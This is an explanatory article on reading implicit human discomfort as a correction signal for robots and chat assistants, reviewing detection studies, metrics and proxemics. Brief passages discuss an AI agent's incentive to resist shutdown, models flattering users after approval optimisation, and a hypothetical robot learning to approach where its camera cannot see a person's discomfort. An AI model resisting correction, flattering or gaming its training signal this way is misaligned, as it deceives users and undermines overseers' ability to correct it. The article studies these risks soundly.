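# Reading implicit human discomfort as a correction signal for robots and conversational AI

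## What implicit discomfort is and what it could correct

People often show that a machine has made them uneasy without saying so. They lean away, look elsewhere, hesitate or stop talking. Since the early 2000s, engineers have tried to detect these signs and use them to correct the machine's behaviour. The work began in robotics and affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. It is now also relevant to AI safety, where researchers study whether people can still stop and change a system that acts largely on its own.

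A home robot is carrying a tray of tea towards a woman in an armchair. When the tray is about a metre away, she leans back and turns her head slightly, but says nothing. The robot's only instruction is to deliver the tea. In another case, a man is drafting a letter to his landlord with a chat assistant. His messages have been three or four sentences long, but after one long answer from the assistant he writes only "fine". Both people may want a change that they haven't asked for.

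### Signals and commands

The lean and the terse reply are implicit signals, meaning behaviour that carries information about a person's reaction but isn't intended to instruct the machine. An explicit command is a word, gesture or button press that is intended to instruct it, such as "stop". *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) proposes training machines on people's facial reactions. It acknowledges that reactions probably carry less information in a given time than deliberate teaching and may be harder for a machine to interpret, but they require no extra effort because people react anyway.

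A signal differs from a command in the person's intention, which a camera cannot record. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024) gives the example of facial expressions, which people adjust when they know someone is watching, so a frown can be partly an act of communication. The paper therefore defines the two kinds of communication without reference to intention. Communication is explicit if the receiver can interpret it directly, and implicit if interpreting it takes subjective inference. This definition is convenient for engineers, but it leaves out a distinction that matters a good deal for correction, since a machine that overrides an order has failed in a different way from one that misses a hint.

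*Explicating "Implicit Interaction"* (Serim and Jacucci, 2019) compares five meanings of "implicit" in research on human–computer interaction and adopts a refined version of the one based on intention. It applies the word to the link between an action and one particular effect. The woman leans back to get her face away from the tray, not to stop the robot. If the robot stops, that may still be appropriate, but the designer cannot justify it by saying that she ordered it.

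Some behavior is hard to classify as either a command or an implicit signal. A raised hand may be an order to halt, a flinch to protect the face, or a reach for the cup. A sigh is an indirect command if someone means it to make a voice assistant cut its answer short, but for the assistant it is an implicit signal if it was meant for a husband in the next chair. Recordings of the two sighs might be identical.

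Signals also turn into commands over time. A person who finds that the lights come on when she enters a room will sooner or later enter it to turn on the lights. Serim and Jacucci cite an experiment in which two people in different places could control a shared workspace only indirectly, by talking to each other; participants began to alter their conversation to steer the workspace. A woman who discovers that leaning back halts the robot will probably start doing it on purpose, which gives the robot a stop command that nobody designed or tested.

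### Discomfort and the reactions that resemble it

Discomfort here means unease about what the machine is doing or is about to do. Early work estimated a related state, anxiety, from physiological signals. In *Anxiety detecting robotic system*, Rani, Sarkar and colleagues (2004) recorded these signals with wearable sensors and had a mobile robot respond to the estimated anxiety. Kulic and Croft, in *Anxiety detection during human-robot interaction*, then studied people's reactions to the motion of a robot arm. The arm followed paths from two planning programs, one conventional and one that minimised the force of a possible collision, while people reported their responses and instruments recorded their physiology.

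Anxiety is an awkward target, because a person can be tense and still content. Lechuga Redondo, Sciutti and colleagues (2021), in *Can Robots Impact Human Comfortability During a Live Interview?*, give the example of two people in a competitive game who feel highly stressed but want to keep playing. The researchers instead study "comfortability", a term from their group's earlier paper, *Can Robots Elicit Different Comfortability Levels?* (Lechuga Redondo, Vignolo and colleagues). It means a person's approval or disapproval of the situation that an interaction has produced, in so far as this affects whether they want to stay in the interaction or leave it. Unlike comfort, which a sofa can give, comfortability is purely psychological and arises only between parties who are interacting.

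To test the idea, the group asked people online to imagine a television interview on a sensitive topic. One hundred people read sentences describing the interviewer's actions, and 96 others watched videos of the humanoid robot iCub performing a selection of them. On a scale from 1 (extremely uncomfortable) to 7 (extremely comfortable), the unpleasant actions averaged 2.54 in text and 2.49 on video, and the pleasant ones averaged 5.64 and 5.70. Everyone was imagining the encounter, so the study shows that people can use the scale sensibly, but not how much a robot in the room would change their ratings. The more practically important result is that the same rating could come with quite different emotions. For example, a remark about a bad smell produced mainly shame, and a question about the interviewee's "stupid values" produced mainly anger. A low score is therefore a sign that someone wants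 to get away, but it gives a robot little information about what to correct.

Surprise at an error can look much like discomfort. Suppose the robot brings the woman in the armchair coffee instead of tea, and she frowns. It should correct this by bringing the tea, not by keeping a greater distance. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught a robot by demonstration. They frowned and averted their gaze after its mistakes, and smiled and nodded after correct behaviour. Some participants were much more expressive than others, and some showed incongruent reactions, which made responses to mistakes harder to tell from responses to correct behaviour. The woman also averts her gaze in roughly the same way when the only problem is that the robot is too close.

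In the chat case, the more likely explanation is dissatisfaction with a result. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) defines such dissatisfaction as an affective reaction to a response that seems to miss what the user intended, preferred or needed. One user in the paper's data asked ChatGPT for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches, received a flowery one and replied "SHORTER". This is an explicit command about the text, but its bareness is also an implicit signal about the user. Nothing suggests unease about the assistant's behavior, and a shorter text would resolve the complaint. Even a plainly negative reply may not mean that the answer was bad. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers two other possible causes, poorly written requests and refusals by the model.

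A settled preference is also different, because it need not involve any feeling at the time. The woman may like her tea on the side table. Discomfort often passes sooner than a preference does, so a robot that treated every lean as a preference might keep its distance for months because she had a stiff neck one day.

### What a correction changes

A correction can act at three levels. The lightest halts the current action, so the robot stops where it is or the assistant does not go on to the next step. The second alters the action, so the robot lowers the tray and moves round to the side, or the assistant offers a shorter draft. The deepest changes the system's goal. For example, the robot's standing goal might change from "bring the tray within arm's reach" to "put it on the side table", or a developer might retrain the model behind the assistant.

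Mistakes become more serious in the same order. A needless halt wastes a few seconds, but the effects of a wrong revision repeat every day, and the person affected may never find out the cause. It therefore seems reasonable to let one ambiguous lean slow the robot, but to require much more evidence before changing its goal.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three main reasons for changing an AI agent's goal: the designer specified it wrongly, the agent learned a sound specification wrongly, or people now want something else. Any of these could explain the woman's lean. The designer may have chosen too short a distance, the robot may have learned its distances from people who were standing, or the woman may have felt differently since the robot last bumped her chair. She could also have leaned even though the goal is fine. As an example of a wrongly specified goal, Hudson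 describes developers who optimised for user approval and got models that flattered their users. An engineer who made "no visible discomfort" the goal would be taking a similar risk.

A system can detect the need for one of these changes and still not accept it. A system is corrigible if it lets people stop, change or retrain it without resisting. The term comes from Soares and colleagues, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement of their work, *New paper* (2014), applies the word to a system that goes along with whatever "its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though a rational agent would ordinarily have incentives to resist. Even without malice, an agent with almost any goal has some reason to stay on, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if the agent is switched off.

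*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the original requirements for corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. An agent can meet these requirements without always obeying. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows a model to object openly and to decline to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent. The model may not lie, commit sabotage or escape to prevent a legitimate overseer from stopping it.

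These accounts all start from somebody trying to correct the system. In Hudson's formal version, a corrigible goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates that arrive through "designated channels". Someone who leans away is not trying to correct the robot, and ordinarily nobody has designated leaning as a channel. Strictly, then, a robot waiter that keeps coming while the woman shrinks into her chair is serving her badly but is not incorrigible.

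That verdict may be too quick, because Anthropic also wants its models to avoid actions that their overseers "would prohibit if asked", and discomfort is evidence about what a person would prohibit. In the off-switch game, a mathematical model of shutdown, even an explicit request to shut down works as evidence of what the person wants. If commands matter because of what they reveal, a sign of discomfort is a weaker form of command. But it can't replace a command if the purpose of commands is to leave the decision with a human, since the machine still decides what the sign means.

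### Scoring a detector

All of this assumes that the machine can recognise discomfort. To test that, researchers score the detector against ground truth, a record of what the person felt or judged. Saito and colleagues used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They counted a user message as dissatisfied if it came directly after such an answer, and 17.8% of the 824 messages did. That share is the base rate, which is how often the state occurs among all the moments the system examines.

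Asking people on the spot can miss their discomfort. In live interviews by Lechuga Redondo and colleagues, the robot iCub interrupted, ignored and misunderstood its guests, then asked whether they would like to keep talking. One replied, "why not?" After interviewing only three people for the main study, the researchers had the impression that people rarely answer such a question negatively, whatever they feel.

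The table below applies an invented detector to 1,000 messages, with the base rate that Saito and colleagues found.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User dissatisfied | 120 | 58 | 178 |
| User not dissatisfied | 120 | 702 | 822 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 120 out of 240, or 50%. Recall is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, here 120 out of 178, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and drops sharply if either is poor. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 57%.

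Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is much less helpful. This detector gets 822 of the 1,000 messages right, but so would one that never raised an alarm. *Comfortability Definition, Elicitation, Analysis and Recognition under a Human-Robot Interaction Perspective* (Lechuga Redondo, 2022) reports 76% accuracy for its best comfortability classifier, a figure that is hard to judge without knowing how the examples were divided between classes.

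A detector's alarms become even less reliable when it moves to a setting where discomfort is rarer. Suppose the same detector, with the same error rates, is used with the woman in the armchair, and she is uneasy in 10 of every 1,000 moments. It would catch about 7 of them and raise about 145 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be right. Whether that is tolerable depends on the correction. A robot could slow down slightly 145 times without anyone minding much, but asking "Are you all right?" 145 times would soon make her uncomfortable.

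### From a sign to a change

The engineering has five steps in sequence: sensing, interpreting, responding, learning, and checking who stays in charge. Sensing produces only a measurement, such as the woman's shoulders moving back by ten centimetres. *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026), which classifies nonverbal behaviour towards robots, likewise treats smiles and laughter as observable behaviours, not as direct estimates of what someone feels.

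Interpretation adds the guess that the tray is making her uneasy. This is plausible, since *SensHRPS* (2025) notes that intrusions into personal space cause discomfort and stress, but she may only be making room for the tea. Chat systems also have to infer discomfort from what a user does. A model that Saito and colleagues tested wrongly labeled a pasted line of code as dissatisfaction, apparently because it did not follow on from the previous answer.

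The robot then responds by carrying on, asking, changing its approach or stopping. The learning step is to decide whether anything from this evening should still affect the robot next week. The last check is that the woman keeps control over the robot. She should still be able to stop it with a word, however good it has become at guessing. And if its training rewards completed deliveries, someone has to check that it has not learned to approach from an angle where its camera cannot see her lean back.

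## Checking whether visible signs match what people feel

No instrument measures discomfort directly, so any ground truth about how the woman in the armchair feels has to rest on somebody's judgement. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that this judgement can come from the person being studied, an observer, or the scientist, who may assume, for example, that spiders frighten people.

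### Ways of recording discomfort

The least intrusive method is a questionnaire after the session, but one rating for a whole session can't show which of the robot's movements caused the trouble, and the delay may change the answer. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares two collections of recorded speech. Speakers in the first rated their feelings straight after each monologue, while those in the second did so after watching recordings of themselves. Speakers and outside raters agreed about how positive or negative the feeling was at 0.30 in the first collection and 0.78 in the second, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Some of the difference may arise because people watching themselves on video are partly outside observers. The second collection also consisted of acted conversations, and actors try to make feelings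 visible.

Live reports don't depend on memory. People can move a slider or press a button while the robot is working, but this takes attention and may alter the behaviour researchers want to study. A stop button, such as one used to halt an approaching robot, records only the point at which someone has had enough, so it misses the unease that people tolerate.

Researchers can also ask outside coders to watch the video and mark signs of discomfort. This takes no effort from the participant, but coders can only mark discomfort that is visible. Another option is to create a situation that almost anyone would dislike. In *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car that approached a slower truck and began to brake only nine metres behind it. This made discomfort likely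 but didn't show that a given passenger felt it, so the researchers also assessed perceived discomfort.

These comparisons usually treat self-report as the correct answer, but it can be wrong. Some people struggle to put their feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), a study of written posts, kept some self-labels that looked wrong because nobody else could verify what the writers had felt.

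### The Comfort Level Device

In the summer of 2004, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire tried to get people to report their comfort live while busy with another task. *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions* (Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn) describes how 28 volunteers, one at a time, shared a mock living room with a human-sized robot. Each held a small box with a slider that ran from a happy face to a sad one, and a radio link sent the slider's position to a computer about ten times a second. The volunteers walked between a table and a whiteboard, copying out book titles, while the robot moved around them and sometimes got in their way.

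The researchers judged only seven people's slider data to be very reliable. Most volunteers forgot the device after the first task, and the cameras' radio signals corrupted the readings until the team filtered them. One man registered discomfort by taking the cap off a pen. Still, the seven people with reliable data largely agreed that they disliked the robot blocking their path, heading straight for them or moving behind their backs. Two of them used the slider to report discomfort when the robot was behind them, but they kept writing and showed no other sign of it.

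Koay, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical results from using a comfort level device in human-robot interaction studies*, compared visible signs of discomfort with 58 moments that seven subjects had marked as uncomfortable. Two researchers then coded videos of the subjects for visible discomfort across 12 robot behaviours. Both coders noticed 31% of the marked moments, and at least one coder noticed 64%. The coders agreed on 25 moments of visible discomfort, and 72% of these matched a moment that the subject had marked.

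These percentages correspond to about 18 moments that the subjects and both coders identified. A detector that raised an alarm only when both coders agreed would have had a precision of 72%, a recall of 31% and an F1 of 43%. Neither coder saw anything in about 21 of the 58 moments. Some of the seven apparent false alarms may have been correct, since a person absorbed in writing can forget to move a slider. However, seven subjects is a very small sample, and if these seven had used the device most consistently, the other volunteers might have been easier or harder to read.

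The team later replaced the slider with buttons, because people had moved it only when they were uncomfortable instead of adjusting it continuously. In Koay, Zivkovic and colleagues (2006), *Methodological Issues of Annotating Vision Sensor Data using Subjects' Own Judgement*, nine volunteers led a robot down a corridor and pressed "Too Close" or "Too Far". Most of them looked at the device before pressing. A gaze detector trained on such recordings might wrongly learn to treat looking down at the hands as a sign of discomfort.

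### Training on what observers see

A detector trained on coders' labels learns to imitate the coders. A program that perfectly reproduced the joint verdicts of the two Hertfordshire coders would get a perfect score against their labels, but would miss 69% of the moments that the subjects had marked. Training it on moments that either coder had noticed would let it catch up to 64% of the subjects' marked moments, probably with more false alarms.

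Labels based on visible reactions are common. In *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), a competition to detect robot errors in conversation, two coders marked observable reactions in recordings of 42 users. This method is reasonable for testing whether visible reactions reveal errors, but with it, a user who hid her annoyance gets the same label as one who felt none.

El-Tawil and colleagues measured how much this matters for speech. When a model trained on outsiders' labels judged how calm or excited speakers were, its agreement was 0.48 with other outsiders but only 0.03 with the speakers themselves. For how positive or negative speakers felt, its agreement with them was around 0.3. That rose to as much as 0.8 when the content mattered greatly to the speaker and fell to nearly zero when it mattered little. This last finding is tentative because a language model rated how much the content mattered.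 If something similar holds for robots, they will recognise distress about a serious matter far better than mild unease about a minor one, and a home robot is likely to cause mostly mild unease.

Feelings can be hard to read in written messages too. In the simulated customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between writers and outside readers about what the writers felt averaged only 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Readers sometimes mistook annoyance for neutrality.

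In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) used labels from the users themselves rather than from coders. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After replying to each utterance, people pressed a button to say whether it had been a mistake, and they marked 27% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes. The best model trained on videos of the conversations scored 0.48 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The same method scored 0.78 on short internet clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the software could recognise confusion when it was obvious.

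Human observers did no better. Seventeen people watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly on average, and their answers showed no agreement with one another. Six of the 20 contained a mistake, so always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. They also wonder whether the button was partly responsible, since someone who has just pressed it to report a problem has less reason to react visibly.

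### A coffee robot in a university corridor

Outside the laboratory, people seem to react far more. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot arm in a university corridor for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter present. The robot did not speak with customers. They programmed it to make occasional errors, such as leaving out the capsule or the cup, and it also made unplanned ones. Forty-nine people took part in 39 interactions, 13 of them in groups of two to seven. The robot made 43 errors across 25 of the interactions.

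People visibly reacted to 42 of the 43, and the first reaction lasted 9.5 seconds on average. The average delay was 18.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 36.6, so some reactions came very late. A robot that relied on people to notice a missing cup might therefore pour the coffee before anyone visibly reacted.

The high reaction rate is also weak evidence of how well a detector would do. The coders were looking for reactions to errors they had already identified, while a robot has to infer the error from the reaction. The table shows why that is harder by comparing how often each behaviour accompanied an error with how often it appeared elsewhere in an interaction.

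| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |
| Recording the robot | 7% | 44% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because interactions lasted more than five minutes on average and gave people many more chances to smile than a single error did. Even so, a smile alone is poor evidence of an error. A grimace is much better evidence, but a robot that relied only on grimaces would have missed about four in five errors.

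Many of the signals had nothing to do with the robot. People smiled and talked because of their companions, passers-by or phones as well as the robot, and they looked away when somebody walked past. Only 52% of the 732 sentences they spoke concerned the robot or its task. Phones also hid faces from the cameras. Some people reacted to behaviour the designers had intended, such as the robot gripping the cup tightly or taking two cups so that the coffee wouldn't burn anyone.

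Signals from groups were more informative but harder to use. Every member of every group reacted to the errors, while some people on their own did not. Groups spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with three for individuals. For 96% of errors, someone in the group volunteered more than the fact that something had gone wrong, compared with 15% for individuals. One customer noticed that the robot had dropped a capsule and pointed out that it couldn't brew without one. A robot able to understand speech could have used that information to fix the problem. But groups also produced about four irrelevant sentences a minute, compared with 0.1 for individuals.

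Several things may explain the contrast with the recipe conversations. A missing cup is easier to see than an irrelevant comment, the customers wanted their coffee, and they could talk to friends or step in and help. More importantly, Stiber and colleagues had only the coders' annotations, because few people answered the follow-up survey. Their study shows that people respond visibly to a robot's errors, but not whether the customer who smiled at a dropped capsule was uneasy, amused or both.

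### What a face can show

The case against inferring feelings from faces applies well beyond robots. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that each emotion has its own facial expression. This view holds only if people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face and people who don't feel it rarely do. For a detector, the first condition limits recall and the second affects precision.

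The evidence for the first condition is weak. One analysis they report combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants and covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The expected facial expression appeared in about 19% of emotional events. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.32, so the expression is better than chance but far from reliable as a sign of emotion. The second condition is mostly untested, because few studies report how often the expression appears without the emotion.

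Defenders of face reading can reply that 0.32 is useful information if a system combines it with other evidence. Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry social information, but object to treating a face as a diagnosis. When the woman frowns, leans back and has a tray near her chin, a robot has much better reason to slow down than to announce that she is angry.

People in different cultures pose some emotions in similar ways, which some cite as evidence that faces show what people feel. In one study that the review describes, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed the faces they believed they made for different emotions, and their poses for anger, fear and surprise had a good deal in common. But people's spontaneous faces often differ from their poses. Northeastern University's *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, an account of later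 research by Barrett and others, reports that even skilled actors portrayed the same emotion with many different faces.

A better reply, for engineers, is that a robot only needs to know whether the person wants something to change, not which emotion they feel. The 19% figure concerns six emotions, none of which is discomfort. But a small study of anxiety, a closely related state, gives little evidence that faces are a more reliable guide to it. In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 28 students in China practised job interviews with a small humanoid robot. Changes in negative facial expression had almost no correlation with the anxiety the students reported (0.005), and in about nine of the 28 the two measures moved in opposite directions. When the robot nodded and looked at the students attentively, software detected more fear and sadness in their faces, but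 none of their own ratings changed significantly. The researchers attribute this to people being more expressive with an attentive listener. A robot that tried to minimise tense expressions might therefore learn to stop nodding and looking attentive.

Smiles are especially hard to interpret. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compares acted and natural expressions. The researchers first asked 15 people to describe a frustrating experience and show their frustration, and about 90% did not smile. They then gave 27 graduate students a web form that kept rejecting their entries, followed by distorted-text puzzles that no answer could solve. Close to 90% of the students smiled, although they reported being very frustrated. The best of five programs correctly classified 88% of the acted recordings as frustrated, delighted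 or neutral, but only 48% of the natural ones. Developers who test a discomfort detector on acted expressions can expect a similar drop in accuracy on natural ones.

The timing of an expression can provide some of the information missing from a still image. Some people's delighted smiles built up gradually, while some frustrated students began their complaint with a big smile that soon disappeared. Hoque and colleagues' program, which tracked the intensity of each smile over time, distinguished frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy. Human judges were 69% accurate and recognised only about half of the frustrated smiles. This is the most hopeful result here for anyone building a detector, since it suggests that faces may contain information that people overlook. However, the study used only 34 clips from one group of students, and the program had to choose between only two situations.

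### Politeness, group differences and habituation

The frustrated students were alone in the room, so politeness towards another person can't fully explain their smiles. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people may behave socially towards computers, or smile to keep themselves going. Either habit would hide discomfort from a robot. The guest who answered iCub's question with "why not?" may have been hiding discomfort too.

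Such habits probably differ between cultures, but the robot studies are too narrow to show how. All of Yang's participants were Chinese students, and all of Hoque's frustrated smilers were graduate students at MIT. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in small, remote societies. Language differences are more obvious. Nine of the 39 coffee interactions included speech in a language other than English, and the researchers left out the audio of one because they couldn't transcribe it. A robot that understands only English would get less help from customers who speak other languages, and might mistake their complaints for background noise.

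Disability can make a person's expression a poor guide to what they feel. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, so a detector may miss distress. Many autistic people avoid eye contact even when they are at ease, and a detector that treats averted gaze as discomfort would keep interrupting them. Self-report doesn't work for everyone either. Koay and colleagues expected their slider to be unsuitable for people with limited manual control or attention, and a questionnaire doesn't help someone who can't read or answer it.

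An overall accuracy figure can hide all of this. Stiber and colleagues could not collect biographical information in their corridor, and *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* had too few people in each demographic group to test how identity affected the outsiders' judgements. Anyone assessing a detector for a care home should ask for its error rates among people like the residents. A baseline for each person would also help, so that the robot compares the woman's posture with her usual posture rather than an average student's.

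Baselines change, though, as people get used to machines. Seven people returned to the coffee robot, and five stopped filming it. Three paid it less attention, walking away or looking at their phones. Three also reacted when an error they had come to expect did not happen, and one said, "oh it worked this time". A detector trained to associate surprise with failure would have mistaken this reaction for a sign of an error.

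Habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, could mean that a person no longer feels uneasy or has only stopped showing it. After several errors in one visit, people in six of 13 interactions turned to something else or walked off. If a robot fails every day and its owner no longer reacts, she may be content or resigned. If the detector's baseline updates itself, it would gradually come to include signs of resignation, so it makes sense to ask people directly from time to time, even when the detector finds no discomfort.

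### Discomfort that should not stop the task

Even when a robot reads discomfort correctly, it still has to decide how to respond. Suppose a rehabilitation robot is bending a man's knee after surgery, and he grimaces. He came for this exercise, and his physiotherapist warned him that it would hurt. If the robot stopped at every grimace, he would lose much of the benefit. But pain can also signal injury, so the robot should slow down or ask when his reaction goes beyond what the therapist told him to expect. If he tells it to stop, it should do so at once, because he still has the right to end an exercise he agreed to.

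Training for stressful situations raises a similar problem. In the mock interviews, one version of the robot encouraged students and another challenged them with lines such as "Don't be ambiguous." Students rated the challenging robot at 4.64 out of 7 for discomfort, compared with 2.32 for the supportive one. A coach that softened its questions whenever a student looked tense would prepare students poorly for a hostile interviewer. But the study did not test whether harsh practice improves later interviews, so it does not show that a coach should ignore the tension.

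In a car, stopping a maneuver because a passenger seems uncomfortable may be dangerous. If a passenger stiffens because the car is braking hard to avoid a collision, the car should keep braking. Beggiato and colleagues wanted to use detected discomfort to adapt the driving style and the information shown to passengers, and to prevent passengers from taking over at a dangerous moment. A display confirming that the car has detected a truck ahead might calm the passenger without changing how the car brakes. In their simulation, however, the car did brake late, so the right correction would be to brake earlier next time.

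Discomfort that comes from prejudice is harder to deal with. A hospital visitor might tense whenever a delivery robot passes because he dislikes its foreign accent, even though the robot is quiet and keeps well clear of him. If it turned back each time, patients further along the corridor would wait longer for their medicine. In his own kitchen, he could send the robot away without giving a reason. Whether the robot should leave depends much more on who has authority over the task than on how good his reasons are.

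A hospital robot can't tell from a bystander's face why he is uneasy. He may be reacting to an accent, or he may remember a robot that ran over his foot. A system designed to dismiss some reactions as prejudice will eventually dismiss a justified one. It would be safer for the hospital to decide in advance which tasks the robot may slow down or divert when a bystander seems uneasy, and to let it give him more room whenever that doesn't disadvantage patients.

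## Reading distance, gaze, posture and hesitation

A hospital robot has to detect that a visitor is uneasy before it can respond by giving him more room. Its sensors can track where he stands, where he looks, how he holds his body and when his hands stop moving. These cues are all somewhat related to discomfort, but they also change for many other reasons, and two of them measured at the same moment can give conflicting evidence.

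### Distance

Distance is the easiest cue to measure. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in its view, and software uses this to track the gap between a person's torso and the robot, and how quickly that gap changes. The main difficulty is that people are often where they are for practical reasons. A cook stays close to a kitchen robot because the sink is there, and someone in an armchair can't back away without getting up.

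Researchers in proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from others and from robots, can get round this by letting the person stop the robot as it approaches. The distance at which they stop it is the intervention boundary. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) measured how this boundary depends on the position of a robot's arms. Each of 41 people sat in a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walked straight towards them from 3.5 m away, at 0.4 m per second. They pressed a mouse button when it was as close as they found comfortable. The robot held its arms in one of four positions, and each person did the test in a room five metres square and in another half as wide. Afterwards they answered five questions, and the researchers averaged the answers into a comfort score from 1 to 7 (most comfortable).

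| Arms | Forward reach | Average stopping distance, small / large room | 80% boundary | Comfort, small / large room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62 / 66 cm | 88 cm | 4.1 / 4.2 |
| Flexed | 25 cm | 68 / 76 cm | 118 cm | 3.3 / 3.8 |
| Extended | 35 cm | 76 / 79 cm | 126 cm | 3.4 / 3.5 |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 / 98 cm | 147 cm | 3.0 / 2.9 |

The distances run from the centre of the chair to the centre of the robot, not to its hands. Full extension put the hands 45 cm further forward but increased the average stopping distance by only 36 cm in the small room and 31 cm in the large one. On average, people let the hands come 9 to 14 cm nearer than they had let the robot's chest come. The more cautious participants' boundary, in the fourth column, moved by 59 cm, so they kept the hands farther away than they had kept the chest. Gao and colleagues say they can't tell whether people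 were judging by the torso, the hands or the whole posture.

To set a rule for the robot, they pool the stopping distances from both rooms and take the 80th percentile for each arm position. With the arms down, this is 88 cm, so if the robot halts there, about one person in five would already have stopped it. If D is the stopping distance for arm position A, the chance that someone has stopped the robot by distance d is P(D ≥ d | A), and the planning software lets the robot stand at d only if that chance is at most 0.20.

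Suppose the robot starts with its arms straight out and has to get within 1.10 m of someone. Under the 20% limit it must stop at 1.47 m, 37 cm short. If it lowers its arms there, the 88 cm boundary applies instead, and it can continue to 1.10 m with an estimated 8% chance of intervention. A robot that kept a single clearance of 88 cm for every posture would also get to 1.10 m, but with its arms still out, the estimated chance would be 36%. Over 17 target distances between 0.80 and 1.60 m, the robot that could lower its arms reached ten and the one that kept them out reached three.

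These are calculations from recorded stops. Nobody watched a robot drop its arms halfway through an approach, which could be unsettling, and a robot carrying tea can't drop them. The robot also kept moving while people pressed the button and it came to a halt. At 0.4 m per second, half a second of delay brings the robot 20 cm closer, so people probably decided to stop it when it was farther away than the table shows. The participants were mostly young people from a university community in one part of the world, and they met only one small robot, moving at one speed.

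A robot can use a limit of this kind without reading the individual, because the limit comes from explicit commands that the participants gave. It is a reasonable starting distance for someone the robot has just met. But the woman in the armchair may be the one in five who would have stopped the robot sooner, and in that case her lean is the only warning it will get.

### Gaze and pupils

Eye trackers are usually glasses or headsets with small infrared cameras pointed at the eyes. Software uses the images to compute pupil width, gaze direction and the length of each fixation (a period when the eyes rest on one spot). Pupils widen with emotional arousal, but also with mental effort and in dim light.

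Gao and colleagues also recorded their participants' pupils, and the results cast doubt on pupil size as a measure of discomfort. Stopping distance depended on the position of the arms, with no detectable effect of the room, but pupil size depended mainly on the room. For every arm position, peak pupil width was about 10% greater in the small room than in the large one. The arms made little difference to pupil size. In the large room, pupils peaked slightly wider when the arms were down, the position people found most comfortable, than when they were straight out, which is the opposite of what a measure of discomfort should show. The comfort scores mostly agreed with the stopping distances, varying a lot with the arms and only slightly with the room.

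The pupil response may still have reflected a real feeling of pressure that was too weak to make participants stop the robot. Afterwards, 36 of the 41 said that they had felt more constrained by its closeness in the small room. Differences in brightness could also explain the result. The researchers lit both rooms equally, but nearer walls can change how bright a scene looks, and one resting measurement per person can't correct for a difference between rooms. The robot also walked for longer before participants stopped it when its arms were down, which left more time for pupil size to peak. Whatever the cause, a robot that relied on pupil size would have become more cautious in narrow rooms and hardly adjusted its behaviour when its own arms were outstretched.

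*SensHRPS* tests eye data more directly, by using it to predict how comfortable people say they are. Nineteen people wearing eye trackers sat and chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 1.87 m tall with silicone skin on its face. They talked for three minutes at each distance, starting at 2 m and moving to 1.5, 1 and 0.5 m, and rated their comfort out of 10 after each conversation. The researchers summarised each recording in figures such as the minimum, average and spread of pupil width, and used these to train eight kinds of model. They trained each model on all the participants but one and tested it on the one left out, which is the right test for a robot that will meet strangers.

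The best model was a decision tree, which classifies data through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the pupil ever shrank below a certain width. Its F1 score was 0.73, and the smallest pupil width in a recording influenced its classifications most.

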